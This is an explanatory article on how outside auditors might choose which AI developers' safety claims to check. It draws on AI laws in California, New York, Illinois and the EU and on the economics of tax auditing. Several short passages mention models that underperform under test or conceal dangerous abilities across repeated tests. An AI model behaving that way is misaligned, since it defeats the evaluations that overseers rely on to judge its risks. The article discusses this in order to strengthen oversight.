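# Random versus targeted inspections for verifying AI developers' safety claims

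## What AI developers report and who checks it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and report the results themselves. Their reports consist largely of safety claims, which are checkable statements about a model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards or the developer's own safety practices. Governments have started to ask for outsiders to check whether these claims are true. Such a check is called an audit, or an inspection if the examiner visits a site.

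An auditor who cannot check everything has to choose what to check, either at random or by looking for signs that something is wrong. Tax authorities make this choice every year because they receive far more returns than their staff can examine, and economists have studied the results for decades. Auditing of AI developers is much newer, and most of the American laws on the subject take effect in 2027 or later.

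### Self-reported evaluations and how they go wrong

A self-reported evaluation is a test that a developer runs on its own model and reports itself. The result usually appears in a system card (or model card), a long document that the developer publishes with the model.

In a hypothetical test, a developer builds 40 practice computer networks and instructs its new model to break into each one. The company's safety policy requires it to add safeguards before release if the model breaks into 20 or more. The model breaks into 12. The developer reports the score and the threshold in the system card, perhaps in a single sentence. A reader cannot tell from that sentence how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use, which version of the model was tested, or what counted as a break-in.

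The sentence could be wrong because of an honest mistake. Suppose the grading script recognised only the break-in routes its programmer had thought of, and the model found others. The true score might then be 23, which is above the threshold, and nobody at the company would know.

Weak testing is harder to spot, because every number in the report can be correct. The developer gave the model one attempt and one hour per network, while a real attacker would give it fifty attempts and a week. The model did get into 12 networks. The conclusion that readers draw, that this model is not much of a hacker, may still be false. (A model that performs worse under test conditions than in ordinary use produces the same kind of mistake, even if the staff did careful work.)

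Selective reporting means the developer ran the test on several versions of the model and published the lowest score, or ran eight tests and published the five that looked good. Deceit means someone changed the score, or trained the model to fail this particular test.

These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, but the law treats them differently. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Honest errors will mostly fall under this exception, and weak tests probably will too, as long as other companies test in about the same way. The ban therefore covers deceit and perhaps selective reporting, but all four matter to someone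 who wants to know whether the model is dangerous.

They also require different work from an auditor. Reading the transcripts of the 40 attempts would expose the faulty grading script, but it would do little about a weak test, because an auditor can show that a test is weak only by running a stronger one. To find selective reporting, the auditor needs a list of every test the company ran, including any left out of the card. Detecting deceit may require raw logs that staff could not edit, or an employee who discloses it.

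### Random audits, targeted audits and the odds of getting caught

In a random audit, the auditor selects the subject by chance, and every member of the population has a known, nonzero probability of being selected. The probabilities need not be equal. In a targeted audit, the auditor chooses the subject because something suggests that noncompliance is more likely or would do more harm. Tax offices also call these audits risk-based or operational.

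A trigger is a feature or event that causes a targeted audit, such as a size threshold, an odd figure or an incident. In the example above, a score of 19, just under the line of 20, would be a natural trigger, and so would a complaint from an employee. An office with many past audits to learn from can combine many features into a risk score, which ranks subjects by expected noncompliance.

The audit rate is the probability that an auditor examines a given report. Detection power is the probability that an audit finds a false statement that is there. A false statement gets caught only if both things happen, so for a single audit

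*probability of getting caught = audit rate × detection power.*

Suppose a system card contains 60 checkable claims, an auditor picks six at random, and the audit method detects a false claim half the time. The audit rate is 10% and the detection power is 50%, so a given false claim has a 5% chance of being found. Doubling the number of claims examined would raise that chance to 10%, and so would using a perfect method on the same six. The selection of claims mostly concerns the audit rate, while much of the debate about AI auditing concerns detection power, meaning how much access auditors get and how hard they look. A proposed scale, the AI Assurance Levels, grades audits by how much certainty they can offer.

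Detection power also affects how an audit's results should be interpreted. The noncompliance rate is the share of reports, or of reported value, that is wrong, whether or not anyone finds the errors. If auditors find faults in 10% of randomly drawn claims using a method that misses half of all faults, the noncompliance rate is closer to 20%.

### Laws and pledges as of December 2026

California's law set the pattern in the United States. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind it. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to verify their claims.

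California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places more duties on large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within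 15 days of discovering it.

Developers disclose a good deal, but much less of it is verified. SB 53 does not require an audit. A large developer must state how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it could apparently comply by stating that none did. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the statute does not give it a similar duty for system cards. Ziosi also expects that California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

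Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that bring it close to California's law from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final act dropped the third-party audits included in earlier drafts but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, broad authority to write and enforce rules, so the department could still require checks.

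Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed an act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

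The developer chooses the auditor, who must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that contains the reporting duties. The same section contains a ban on false statements, worded like California's, so the audit covers whether the system card is true. But the act does not require the auditor to rerun any tests. An auditor could read the company's procedures, interview staff, find everything in order and never learn that the grading script was broken.

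California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors designated by the state (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law doesn't require developers to use one, and the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer might still want an audit because courts may treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from a model.

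A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and from that date bars unregistered people from selling or conducting audits of compliance with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors and recommend a bill, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition.

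Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough to establish whether a provider complies, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

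Federal testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

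SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September and agreed on dates for it on 3 December. The companies are to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Evaluators such as METR already do some outside reviews on similar terms.

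### Penalties

In California, a large developer that makes a false statement, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's amendments lowered its caps from $10 million and $30 million to match those in Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

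State penalties are much smaller than European ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to fall under the state penalties, while a provider with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of €300 million in Europe. The state penalties alone give an auditor little leverage, although fines for multiple violations can add up and a public finding of dishonesty may cost a company more than the fine.

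The Illinois act also sets the same maximum penalty for failing to have the annual audit done as for lying in a safety report. A developer with something serious to hide could therefore skip the audit and pay the penalty, though the missing report would be noticeable because the act requires it to be published.

### What selects the thing examined

These measures differ in what brings a developer, a model or a report before an outside examiner.

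| Measure | What an outsider examines | What selects it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Incident reports | Event: an incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports, plus anything the regulator adds by rule | Event; regulator's discretion |
| Illinois act | Each large developer's compliance | Calendar: every year |
| | Incident reports | Event: an incident |
| California SB 813 | Whatever a developer submits | The developer's own choice |
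| California AB 1405 | The conduct of auditors | Event: an alleged violation; then the agency's discretion |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet | None |
| EU AI Act | Documents and the model itself | The Commission's discretion, sometimes after an expert alert |
| June 2026 executive order | New models before release | Event: a coming release above a capability threshold, if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | "Model safety" at six companies | Calendar for hiring the auditor; the choice of what to examine is open |

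None of the entries in the right-hand column mentions random selection. The texts of SB 53, SB 813 and the Illinois act do not require it, and neither do the Commission's powers under the AI Act. Published summaries of the other measures do not mention such a requirement.

The choice between random and targeted inspection may matter little when deciding which companies to audit. Illinois will have every large developer audited every year, and there are few such companies to sample from. The choice arises again within each audit. A large developer may release several models a year, each with a system card containing many claims, and an auditor with a few weeks and a reading room will test some of those claims and take the rest on trust. The Illinois act lets the auditor decide which claims to test, apart from a reference to generally accepted auditing standards. It does require the audit report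 to describe the methodology and the information reviewed, so readers may be able to see how the auditor chose, unless that part is redacted.

### Three jobs for an inspection programme

Whether random or targeted inspections are better depends on their purpose. Inspections can catch violations, so that someone corrects or punishes them, or deter violations. Economists distinguish general deterrence, in which everyone behaves better because an audit is possible, from specific deterrence, in which a subject behaves better after an audit. Inspections can also measure how common violations are, which a legislature would want to know before tightening or relaxing a law.

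The best selection rule may depend on the purpose of the audit. In a hypothetical set of 100 safety claims, five are false, and an auditor can examine ten claims and never misses a false one. A trigger flags 20 claims, including four of the five false ones. If the auditor draws all ten from the flagged group, the audit will find two false claims on average. Drawing ten at random from all 100 would find an average of 0.5, so the trigger is much better for catching violations.

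A targeted sample gives a misleading estimate of the noncompliance rate. Finding two false claims in ten suggests a rate of 20%, four times the true 5%. A random sample gives the right rate on average, but a sample of only ten is imprecise and would contain no false claims 58% of the time.

Deterrence depends on what the developer knows. Under the targeted rule, the 80 unflagged claims are never audited, so a developer who works out the trigger can place a false claim among them without risking an audit. Under the random rule, every claim has a 10% chance of an audit, whatever the developer knows. This advantage of the random rule shrinks if the trigger stays secret or depends on something the developer cannot change. In that case, concentrating audits where lying is most tempting may deter more.

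A programme can also mix the methods by using a stratified sample, in which an auditor draws at random from different groups at different known rates, then weights the results to represent the whole. The auditor might take eight of the 20 flagged claims and two of the other 80. Each sampled claim then stands for 2.5 claims if it was flagged and 40 if it was not. This catches nearly as many false claims as pure targeting, and every claim has some chance of being checked. The estimate of the noncompliance rate is again right on average, but it varies widely because a single false claim in the unflagged pair would add 40 percentage points.

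## Economic models of whom to audit

The economic theory of auditing treats a lie as a bet. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that a criminal may weigh the expected gain against the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, applied this idea to a taxpayer who knows the penalty and the chance of incurring it when deciding how much income to report. According to Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, Allingham and Sandmo derived conditions under which raising either the penalty or the chance of incurring it makes the taxpayer report more.

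### When lying does not pay

The simplest case is one false claim by a risk-neutral reporter, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome. The lie gains *g* if nobody detects it and costs *F* if an auditor does, both compared with telling the truth. If *a* is the audit rate and *d* the detection power, the auditor catches the lie with probability *ad*, and the average payoff from lying is

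*(1 − ad) × g − ad × F.*

Lying does not pay when this is zero or less, which means

*ad ≥ g / (g + F).*

Suppose a false safety claim is worth 100 to a developer if it goes undetected and brings a penalty of 300 if an auditor exposes it. To deter the lie, the chance of getting caught must be at least 100/(100 + 300), or 25%. An auditor that detects half of the false claims it examines must therefore examine at least half of all claims. An auditor that detects only a fifth cannot deter the lie even by examining every claim, because the developer would still have an 80% chance of getting away with it. Deterrence would then require either a better auditing method or a penalty of at least 400 with every claim examined.

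Only the ratio of penalty to gain matters here. A penalty equal to the gain requires a 50% chance of getting caught, and a penalty nine times the gain requires 10%. Taken literally, this recommends enormous penalties and hardly any audits, and Graetz and colleagues repeat a joke that economists' usual advice is to hang people with probability zero. They treat fines as fixed, since legislatures set them under legal and political limits, and the auditor has to work with what is left. (The caps on American penalties for AI developers are limits of this kind.)

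Attitudes to risk also shift the threshold. A reporter who dislikes risk needs less auditing than the formula implies. A company that expects to fail unless it releases a model soon might behave as if it liked risk, and would then need more auditing.

### Auditing only the reassuring reports

A lottery over all reports at the required rate would satisfy the deterrence condition, but it would waste most of its audits. Suppose 80 of 100 taxpayers owe 100 each and the other 20 owe nothing, the fine is still 300, and audits always find the truth. A lottery with a 25% audit rate audits 25 people, 20 of whom have already admitted that they owe the full amount. If the tax office instead audits 25% of only the returns that claim no tax is due, a liar still faces a 25% chance of an audit, and the office needs just five audits.

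Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, studied a simpler version of this idea, a cut-off rule under which the tax office announces an income level, audits every report below it and leaves every report above it alone. In their model, cut-off rules always do at least as well as random audit rules, and sometimes better. When taxes and fines are lump sums that don't vary with income, cut-off rules are the cheapest way to get truthful reports.

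One drawback of the rule is that people who earn more than the cut-off can safely report only the cut-off amount, as Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article about this research, points out. People who earn less have to tell the truth because an audit is certain.

That certainty is most useful when fines are small. In the example, a cut-off rule audits all 20 people who claim to owe nothing, while the general lottery audits 25. If there were no fine beyond the unpaid tax, the lottery would have to audit all 100 people to deter lying, but the cut-off rule would still audit only 20. When fines are heavy, a lower chance of being audited is enough to deter lying. If 40 of the 100 taxpayers had owed nothing, the cut-off rule would have needed 40 audits and the lottery 25, so either rule can need fewer audits when taxes depend on income.

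Kim Border and Joel Sobel later worked out the best audit scheme for a tax office that could also set taxes and fines. In their scheme, according to Caltech, the audit rate falls gradually as reported income rises, and people whom an audit finds truthful get a rebate, so that they would want an audit. Border did not expect rebates ever to become law. He thought it unfair to pay some honest people and not others at random, and the theory would also restrict the rebates to certain income classes.

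Safety claims have a similar asymmetry. In the earlier example, a developer must add safeguards if its model breaks into 20 or more of 40 practice networks. A developer gains little with a regulator by inflating its score to 25 (though it might want to impress customers), so an auditor could concentrate on scores below 20. This targeted rule is hard to game. A developer who learns that auditors look closely at a score of 19 can report 12 instead, but if they look closely at every score below 20, it can avoid scrutiny only by reporting a score that requires it to add safeguards.

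The weakness of the cut-off rule is that its audits find nothing if it works. Everyone below the cut-off has told the truth, so each audit costs money and recovers none. Once the returns are in, the tax office would therefore like to skip the audits. If taxpayers foresee this, the announcement is what Graetz and colleagues call an "empty threat", and people go back to lying. The rule depends on commitment, meaning that the auditor can bind itself in advance to audits it will later see no point in.

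Some tax enforcement comes close to following an audit rule announced in advance. In the United States, Internal Revenue Service (IRS) computers compare the wages on a tax return with the wages the employer reported, and taxpayers know that a lower figure will be noticed. But the IRS keeps the formula behind many of its other audits secret, which is one reason Graetz and colleagues went on to model a tax office that makes no binding promises.

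### The inspection game

When the auditor can't commit to an audit policy in advance, it and the developer each try to anticipate the other. In the following game, a developer files a reassuring report, true or false, and an auditor decides whether to examine it. As before, a lie gains the developer 100 if it goes undetected and costs it 300 if it is caught. An audit costs 40 and always finds the truth. An undetected lie costs the auditor 400, perhaps because it has to answer for the harm. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first.

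| | Auditor examines the report | Auditor skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the truth | 0, −40 | 0, 0 |
| Developer lies | −300, −40 | 100, −400 |

No cell in the table is stable. If the developer always tells the truth, the auditor saves money by skipping the report. If the auditor always skips it, the developer lies. The auditor should then examine the report, so the developer should tell the truth, and the cycle repeats. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

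The auditor examines 25% of reports, the rate from the deterrence condition. The developer lies 10% of the time, because at that rate skipping a report costs the auditor 0.1 × 400 = 40 on average, the same as an audit. Three quarters of the lies go undetected, so 7.5% of all reports are undetected lies.

If the auditor could commit to a rate slightly above 25%, the developer would stop lying, and the auditor would spend about 10 per report instead of losing 40. The audit rate is almost the same with or without commitment, but the developer knows that a committed auditor will keep auditing after the lies have stopped.

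If the cost of an audit doubles, the auditor in equilibrium still examines 25% of reports, but the developer now lies 20% of the time. If the penalty triples to 900, the audit rate drops to 10% and the developer lies exactly as often as before, because the lower audit rate offsets the larger penalty. This last result depends on who collects the penalty. In the model by Graetz and colleagues, the tax office keeps the fines, so a larger fine makes audits more profitable and lying falls. An AI auditor with no share in the fines is closer to the case in the table above.

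Graetz and colleagues also divide taxpayers into habitual compliers, who report honestly whatever the incentives, and strategic ones. In their model, increasing the share of strategic taxpayers does not change the total number of lies, because each one lies less often. This holds only while audits are worth conducting. When audits cost too much or honest low reports are very common, the tax office never audits, and every strategic taxpayer with income to hide lies.

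AI audits could have the same outcome. Suppose that of 1,000 reports, 900 concern models below a danger threshold and 100 concern models above it, and that half of those 100 come from developers willing to lie. If all 50 lie, the auditor sees 950 reassuring reports, of which 5.3% are false. In the game above, an audit is worth its cost only if at least 10% are false. An auditor who decides case by case would therefore examine none of them, and all 50 lies would go undetected. A legally fixed audit rate would prevent this, but it would require many audits that look pointless individually.

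A regulator may also be able to commit to only part of its policy. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models a regulator that sets a standard for each firm, such as a pollution limit, and cannot use fines or payments. If the regulator can commit to both its standards and its inspections, it inspects firms in the middle of the range at random and rewards honest ones with a looser standard. If it can commit to only one of the two, it does best with a rule under which each report either always or never leads to an inspection.

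A regulator that commits only to standards can still make its inspections credible by announcing that a firm due for inspection will face an impossibly strict standard if the inspection does not happen. The firm would refuse to operate under that standard, so the regulator gains nothing by skipping the inspection. A rule that no model may be released before its inspection would give an AI regulator a similar reason to inspect, but only if the regulator wants the model released.

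### Surprise visits and scheduled ones

When inspections repeat, the auditor also has to decide when to inspect. A firm that knows the date can tidy up just before the visit and relax just after it. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models this problem with a firm whose quality changes over time, partly by luck and partly through effort that nobody else can see. The firm profits from its reputation, and each inspection makes its current quality public.

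If the regulator cares mainly about the firm's effort, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment, however long ago the last one was. With an average of one inspection a year, the firm always faces about an 8% chance of a visit in the next month. Choosing one random date in each calendar year would work less well, because a firm inspected in January could relax for the rest of the year.

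If the regulator mainly wants information, random timing is wasteful. An inspection a week after the last one will probably reveal nothing new, since quality has had little time to change. Varas and colleagues find that periodic reviews are best in this case. When both purposes matter, the best policy combines periodic reviews with random inspections. The regulator does not inspect a firm again for a fixed period after an inspection. When that period ends for a group of firms, the regulator inspects a fraction of them and moves the rest into a pool that it inspects at random.

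These results assume that the regulator can commit to its policy and that reputation takes the place of fines. If the regulator cannot commit, scheduled inspections have an advantage unrelated to information. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) begins with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had come to trust Boeing to certify nearly all of its own work, and a congressional investigation largely blamed the accidents on insufficient oversight.

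In their model a firm can see whether it complies with a regulation and reports this to a regulator, who can verify it only through a costly inspection. The best equilibrium for a regulator without commitment works as follows:

- While the firm reports that it complies, it pays no fines and receives inspections at regular, predictable intervals.
- When it reports a violation, it pays a lump sum and then a steady fine until it complies again. Inspections stop in the meantime.
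- The lump sum is smaller if the firm discloses the violation early, which removes the temptation to stay silent and fix the problem before the next visit.
- If an inspection ever exposed a false report, the firm would pay the maximum fine.

The firm always tells the truth in this equilibrium, so the regulator knows the result of every inspection before it begins. The regulator still inspects on schedule because the firm would notice a missed inspection, conclude that the regulator had stopped watching, and stop making an effort. If inspections were random, the firm could not tell whether the regulator had skipped an inspection or none had been drawn for that date, so the regulator would be tempted to skip many of them.

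Self-reporting is therefore not the reason a schedule is best. Achim and Knoepfle prove that a regulator who can commit to an inspection policy would spend strictly less with random inspections than with scheduled ones, even though the firm discloses its own violations. Their result suggests that honest disclosure strengthens the case for random visits, because the regulator already has the information that would otherwise justify periodic reviews.

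A regulator might commit to carrying out inspections by having one body plan them and another conduct them. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the financial regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank conducts them, so the body that decides on an inspection does not bear its cost. A regulator could also inspect a fixed share of a large population and publish the records, so that everyone can see whether the inspectors are meeting that target. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the 12 months to April 2021. A handful of AI developers is too small a population for this, but an auditor could publish how many individual claims it drew and checked.

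The case for random visits also depends on how quickly a firm can change its behaviour. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the cost of scheduled inspections grows without limit as compliance becomes less persistent, because a firm can violate the rule for most of the cycle and return to compliance just before the inspection. The cost of random inspections falls as compliance becomes less persistent. An AI company can restrict access to its model's weights the night before a scheduled visit, so verifying those restrictions would call for surprise checks. If a test's logs are stored securely, the company cannot change them later, so a scheduled audit may be enough to check them.

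### Spreading checks thinly or concentrating them

Random inspections may deter nobody if the auditor's budget is so small that each developer is unlikely to be inspected. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses police patrols as a metaphor for deciding whether schools should announce what a test will cover. The best rule depends on how difficult learning is and how much monitoring costs. For students who find learning difficult, Lazear recommends announcing the exact requirements, because incentives spread over the whole subject would be too weak to make them study any of it. Varas and colleagues summarise the result for enforcement as a rule that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise.

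The deterrence condition shows why. Suppose the auditor in the earlier system card example still checks six of 60 claims, but with a method that never misses a lie. The developer gains from lying unless the chance of getting caught is at least 25%, so a 10% audit rate deters no lies. If the auditor announces that all six checks will come from a named list of 24 claims, each claim on the list has a 25% chance of being checked, which is enough to deter lying about it. Lies about the other 36 remain undeterred, as they were before the announcement.

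With a budget of 15 checks, the auditor can deter every lie by drawing from all 60 claims, so restricting the draw would only leave some claims unprotected. The auditor also has to draw from a shorter list if audits are less reliable. If an audit has a 50% chance of detecting a lie, six checks can protect only 12 claims.

This argument for concentrating checks is strongest when every lie is equally tempting. If the developer would gain very little by lying about some claims, a 10% chance of getting caught may already deter those lies, and announcing that those claims won't be checked would remove the deterrent. The developer must also know which claims will be checked before it writes the system card, or the announcement will come too late to deter false ones. If the list never changes, the developer may test carefully for whatever is on it and neglect everything else.

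Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that intermittent, randomly chosen periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for several police objectives. They found support for the theory in traffic data from the Belgian police. An AI auditor could imitate this by picking a subject at random each year, such as biological risk, announcing it early and checking claims about it heavily.

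### Models built for AI audits

All of these models take the auditor's skill as given. In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) instead ask how a government could get private auditors to invest in good methods when it cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. In their simulations, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies gradually copy their highest-earning peers. A high-quality auditor detects unsafe development 60% of the time but earns one unit less than a low-quality auditor, who detects nothing. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding whether to develop AI safely.

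Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not work in the model, for much the same reason that the cut-off rule is hard to stick to. Companies behave well when they face a good auditor, so a good auditor catches nobody and earns no bounties. Auditors learn to save the expense of auditing well, and companies then learn that they can be unsafe.

The alternative is to pay every auditor and take the money back from any who turn out to have missed unsafe behaviour. Good auditors then earn money for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. With a payment of 1.2 units, slightly more than the extra cost of high-quality auditing, many auditors become good and companies become safer. Adding bounties makes this scheme less effective.

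In the model, a good auditor in a market where companies are always unsafe would miss too many of them, lose much of its pay and do worse than a bad auditor, so the market can take a long time to improve. Much larger payments would fix this but would also slow companies down where the risks are low. Reducing the number of companies from 50 to about 10 weakens the scheme's benefits, which matters because few companies build the most advanced AI systems.

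The government also has to learn about the failures that auditors missed before it can take any money back, so Bova et al. say that it needs a strong capacity to monitor the market itself. Incident reports and random re-audits of work that an auditor has approved could supply some of this information. California's planned power to remove auditors from its registry might act as a similar penalty if the state treats carelessly missed failures as misconduct.

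Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model a narrower problem in which an auditor's chance of detecting a violation depends on its size. Privacy laws let people demand that a company delete their data, but a model trained on the data may still carry traces of it. Machine unlearning techniques are meant to remove those traces. Thorough unlearning makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to do it only partly, and an auditor can verify the result only through statistical tests.

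Let *ε* measure how incomplete the removal is. In the main version of the model, one test misses the violation with probability *e^(−ε)*, and *m* independent tests find it with probability

*1 − e^(−mε).*

If each test costs *c* and the fine is *p*, the auditor's best number of tests for a violation of size *ε* is (1/*ε*) × ln(*pε*/*c*), or none if *ε* is below *c*/*p*. When the fine is 100 times the cost of a test, the auditor runs no tests for a violation of size 0.01, about 32 for one of 0.05 and about eight for one of 0.5. The chance of detection is still higher for the violation of 0.5 (98%) than for the one of 0.05 (80%), because larger violations are much easier to detect.

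The economic model predicts that the auditor may be able to run fewer tests as more people ask for deletion. With more requests, thorough unlearning damages the AI model more, so the company does it less thoroughly, which makes the violation easier to detect. Lin and colleagues note that audits in China have declined while deletion requests have grown, which fits the prediction but could have many other causes.

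They also compare an auditor who discloses the number of tests in advance with one who keeps it secret. Disclosure is more cost-effective because it commits the auditor to a level of effort that the company then takes into account. In their experiments, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% over an existing benchmark. That percentage is a poor guide to real savings, since the payoff is a weighted mixture of fines, costs and compliance. But commitment has the same advantage in the inspection game, and an auditor can gain it by disclosing how much it will check while keeping the particular items secret.

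Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the model's relevant characteristics, uses the best possible test and gets independent results each time. They acknowledge that repeated tests on the same model may share errors, which could be a serious problem for claims about dangerous abilities. A model that conceals an ability from one test may also conceal it from the next 30, and the formula would then greatly overstate what the extra tests achieve.

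### Numbers that theory takes as given

Recommending an audit rate from any of these models requires estimates of its inputs. The first is the reporter's belief about the chance of getting caught. In the equilibrium that Graetz and colleagues describe, taxpayers know the tax office's audit strategy. But a developer who believes the chance of getting caught is 5% will act on that belief even if the true figure is 25%, and theory cannot establish what developers believe or how quickly an audit would change their minds.

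An AI developer's gain from lying is also unknown. A taxpayer's gain is roughly the unpaid tax, which an auditor can calculate. A developer's gain may be the value of releasing a model two months before a competitor, which even the developer may not know. Bova et al. say that two of their key inputs, the risk of disaster and the speed gained by neglecting safety, are highly uncertain.

Detection power gets the least attention because most of the models above assume that an audit reveals the truth. Real audits miss some evasion, particularly where wealthy taxpayers have paid for elaborate concealment. Feinstein (1991), in *An econometric analysis of income tax evasion and its detection*, tried to measure how much they miss using individual records from IRS audits for 1982 and 1985. The model has one equation for how much people evaded and another for the fraction that examiners found.

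The audit rate needed to deter lying can vary widely with these inputs. With a penalty of 300, a gain of 50 and a detection power of 80%, a rate of 18% is enough. With the same penalty, but a gain of 300 and a detection power of 50%, the auditor has to examine everything.

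## Experiments with randomly assigned tax audits

Several tax offices have audited randomly chosen people and tracked what they reported afterwards. Their records are the best evidence on specific deterrence, meaning better behaviour by a subject after an audit. In Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, people generally declared more tax after an audit that had found a mistake. In Pakistan, auditors found a lot of unpaid tax, but firms did not change their behaviour afterwards.

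### Why the draw has to be random

Tax offices usually audit returns that look suspicious, which makes the effect of an ordinary audit hard to measure. Suppose an office audits every shopkeeper whose reported profit has dropped from 50,000 to 20,000. Some of them are hiding income and others have had a bad year. Most of those who had a bad year will recover, so average reported profit will rise after the audits even if the audits had no effect.

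When a lottery picks who is audited, the audited and unaudited groups contain roughly equal shares of cheats, careless bookkeepers and people who have had a bad year. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the audits must be the cause. Researchers often compare changes over time instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If audited people report 1,000 more than before and unaudited people report 700 more, the estimated effect is 300.

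Tax offices rarely audit everyone they select at random. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) reports that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, completed about two thirds of its random audits. The rest were not completed mainly because local teams were too busy. Those teams might have skipped the difficult cases, so comparing only the people audited with everyone else could bring back the selection problem. Researchers instead compare everyone selected with people who were not selected, then scale up the difference to account for the audits that were not done. If selection raises reported tax by £100 on average and makes an audit 66 percentage points more likely, each audit raises reported tax by about £150 on average.

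These studies measure what people report, since nobody knows what they actually earned. HMRC re-audited too few people for Advani and colleagues to check later compliance directly. They infer it from the difference between what audited and unaudited people reported, which is reasonable as long as the audits did not change how much people earned.

### What a taxpayer might learn

In Allingham and Sandmo's basic model, the taxpayer already knows the audit rate and the penalty. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that an audit in this model provides no new information and should not affect later returns. An audit can therefore deter the audited taxpayer from future evasion (specific deterrence) only if someone learns something from it.

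What the taxpayer learns could make compliance better or worse. Best, Shah and Waseem (2021), in *Detection Without Deterrence*, model a firm that starts with a belief *p* about its chance of getting caught and goes through an audit that suggests the chance is *x*. Its new belief is

*αx + (1 − α)p,*

where *α* lies between 0 and 1. The weight *α* is larger when the audit is more informative and when the firm was less sure of its original belief.

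When *α* is one half, a firm that expected a 10% chance of being caught and whose audit suggests 40% will now believe the chance is 25%. That is just enough to deter lying in the earlier example, where the penalty is three times the gain. Another firm expected 60%, but its auditor missed a drawer of false invoices, which suggests a chance of 20%. This firm will now believe the chance is 40% and may cheat more than before.

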